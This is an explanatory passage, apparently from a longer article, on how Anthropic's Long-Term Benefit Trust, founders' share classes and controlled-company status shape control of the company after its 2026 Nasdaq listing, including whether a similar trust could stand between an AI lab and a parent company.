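### Who can override or abolish the trust

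According to NPR, the founders can dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of the voting shareholders approve. Four founders can decide how to vote the Class F share, but any one of the seven can block a dissolution.

The shareholder vote is harder to assess. If the Class F share counted in this vote as it does on general matters, the founders would already have their majority. But Mowshowitz says the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees", which suggests they need employees' votes as well. He explains that Class E shares give employees a vote on special matters, and dissolving the trust is presumably one.

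Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, described to NPR how such an alliance might form. If the trustees wanted to test an advanced model for a couple more months, the founders and employees could together "neutralize their control rights". The founders and employees might not even need a vote, since trustees who knew they would lose it might give way.

Founders and employees would have strong financial reasons to oppose a long delay. Each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion at the time of the listing, and employees together held an estimated $232 billion. If news of the delay cut the share price by 5%, employees would lose about $11.6 billion on paper. In 2023 OpenAI's staff reversed their board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat, and they could also vote.

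They might side with the trust, though. Many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI, and employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. A founder with $20 billion would still keep $4 billion, but the pledge makes the founders less likely to decide out of greed.

The founders would struggle to remove the trust's powers without dissolving the trust. It has a separate class vote on charter amendments that would harm its special rights, and under the charter in force in October, nobody could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent.

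The founders have enough votes to end Anthropic's PBC status or rewrite its purpose, but the board must propose the change first. Their three directors would need a fourth vote to do that, so the change would fail unless the seventh director agreed with them.

### What happens when the founders leave

The Class F share expires once enough founders have left, and the Class E shares expire with it. Class A shareholders would then hold the general votes and could elect the three directors the founders choose now. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point, although he thinks this will happen well after the period when Anthropic expects AI to transform the world.

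KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic would also move to a staggered board after most of the founders leave. If the three shareholder seats came up for election in different years, investors who wanted a more profitable strategy would need three years to replace all three directors. Even then, they would lack a majority as long as the trust kept the other four seats.

The trust would then matter more than it does today, because the founders would no longer share responsibility for the mission. A trustee who joined this year might treat the job as advisory. In twenty years, trustees might have to decide who runs one of the world's most valuable companies, and the trustees who chose them will never have faced such a decision.

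### What "controlled company" status allows

Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have a majority of independent directors, and to leave executives' pay and the nomination of directors to independent directors. A "controlled company", in which one person or group has more than half the votes for directors, is exempt from these rules but must still have an independent audit committee.

Anthropic qualifies for an exemption from rules that would require more independent directors because the trust can elect a majority of the board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which summarises a CNBC report. This result is odd because Anthropic created the trust as an independent check on the company.

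The exemption also helps explain the seventh seat. Under the normal rules, founders who work for Anthropic could not control the committee that nominates directors. As a controlled company, Anthropic can let its executives help choose the director who holds the deciding vote over them. KSL discusses the exemption together with a committee seat for Daniela Amodei, the company's president and board chair.

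### The listing and the warning to investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. HeadTopics called the public offering the largest in history and put the company's value above $1 trillion. Before ringing the opening bell, Dario Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start.

Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests in the short, medium or long term and that "may negatively impact the value of our Class A common stock". It also said that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit. An investor who lost money because of such a delay would therefore find it hard to claim that Anthropic had not disclosed the risk.

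Anthropic can afford some delays. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and Mowshowitz considers it profitable. But the Wall Street Journal put Anthropic's cloud computing commitments at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. Mowshowitz puts the total for computing at roughly $800 billion. A model earns nothing while it stays in testing, and directors who want a delay will have to explain how Anthropic will pay the bills in the meantime.

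### Doubts about enforcement

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She suggested that competition, including from Chinese models with fewer restrictions, might lead labs to reconsider their safeguards. She also worried that people in Silicon Valley are so sure they are helping humanity that they might not ask the right questions about how to measure the benefit.

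The prospectus partly supports her point about competition. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals unless it can use its AI to help build better AI. He also thinks the filing understates both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A director who believed losing the race would be bad for humanity could approve a risky release and sincerely say it served the mission.

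Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, complained that the founders' power leaves "no avenue for public accountability through shareholder activism". This is true of most votes, but giving shareholders more power would not necessarily make Anthropic safer. Activist shareholders could push for more testing or for more revenue, and at Unilever they helped turn the company against a subsidiary's mission.

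Because Anthropic is now listed, an investor with $2 million of its shares can sue over the balancing requirement. Gadinis expects publicity to help too, since investors will ask more questions and the company will want to earn their trust by answering. That should make it easier to find out what Anthropic has done, but it won't give anyone outside the founders and the trust a say in its future decisions.

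### Whether a trust could stand between a lab and a parent

Delaware law would allow the same arrangement inside a corporate group. A parent could own all of a lab's ordinary shares and receive all its profits, while a trust holds one Class T share with no economic value.

How much power the parent gave up would depend on how the seventh director was chosen. If the trust could fill four of the seven seats by itself, the parent could no longer order a release or choose the lab's chief executive. If the parent instead took the role that Anthropic's founders have, it would elect three directors and could reject the trust's candidate for the seventh seat. The parent might accept the second arrangement more readily because, although it wouldn't control the board, it could stop the trust from choosing a majority by itself.

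The parent would also have to give up its power to merge the lab into itself or change the lab's charter without the trust's consent. Copying Anthropic's rule for dissolving the trust would be unsafe because the parent would cast all the ordinary shareholder votes. The founders' consent would be the only other requirement, and by then the founders might be the parent's employees. It would be better to give an outside foundation the veto over dissolution.

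Taxes would be another cost. An American parent can generally deduct a subsidiary's losses from its own profits only if it holds at least 80% of both the subsidiary's votes and its value. A parent that elected three of seven directors would fail that test. If the lab lost $6 billion in a year, the parent would pay about $1.3 billion more in federal tax at the 21% rate. The lab could use the losses to reduce its own taxes later, but only if it became profitable.

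The lab would probably lack a cash reserve like Anthropic's, so the parent would also have to guarantee the lab's funding and computing power under a contract that the trust could enforce.

Few parent companies would pay full price for a lab on these terms, but Google has accepted similar ones as an investor. It holds shares in Anthropic that carry no general vote, and it sells Anthropic computing power worth many billions of dollars. Google refused to let DeepMind leave its control, but it never owned Anthropic, so investing on those terms did not require it to give up control of a business.
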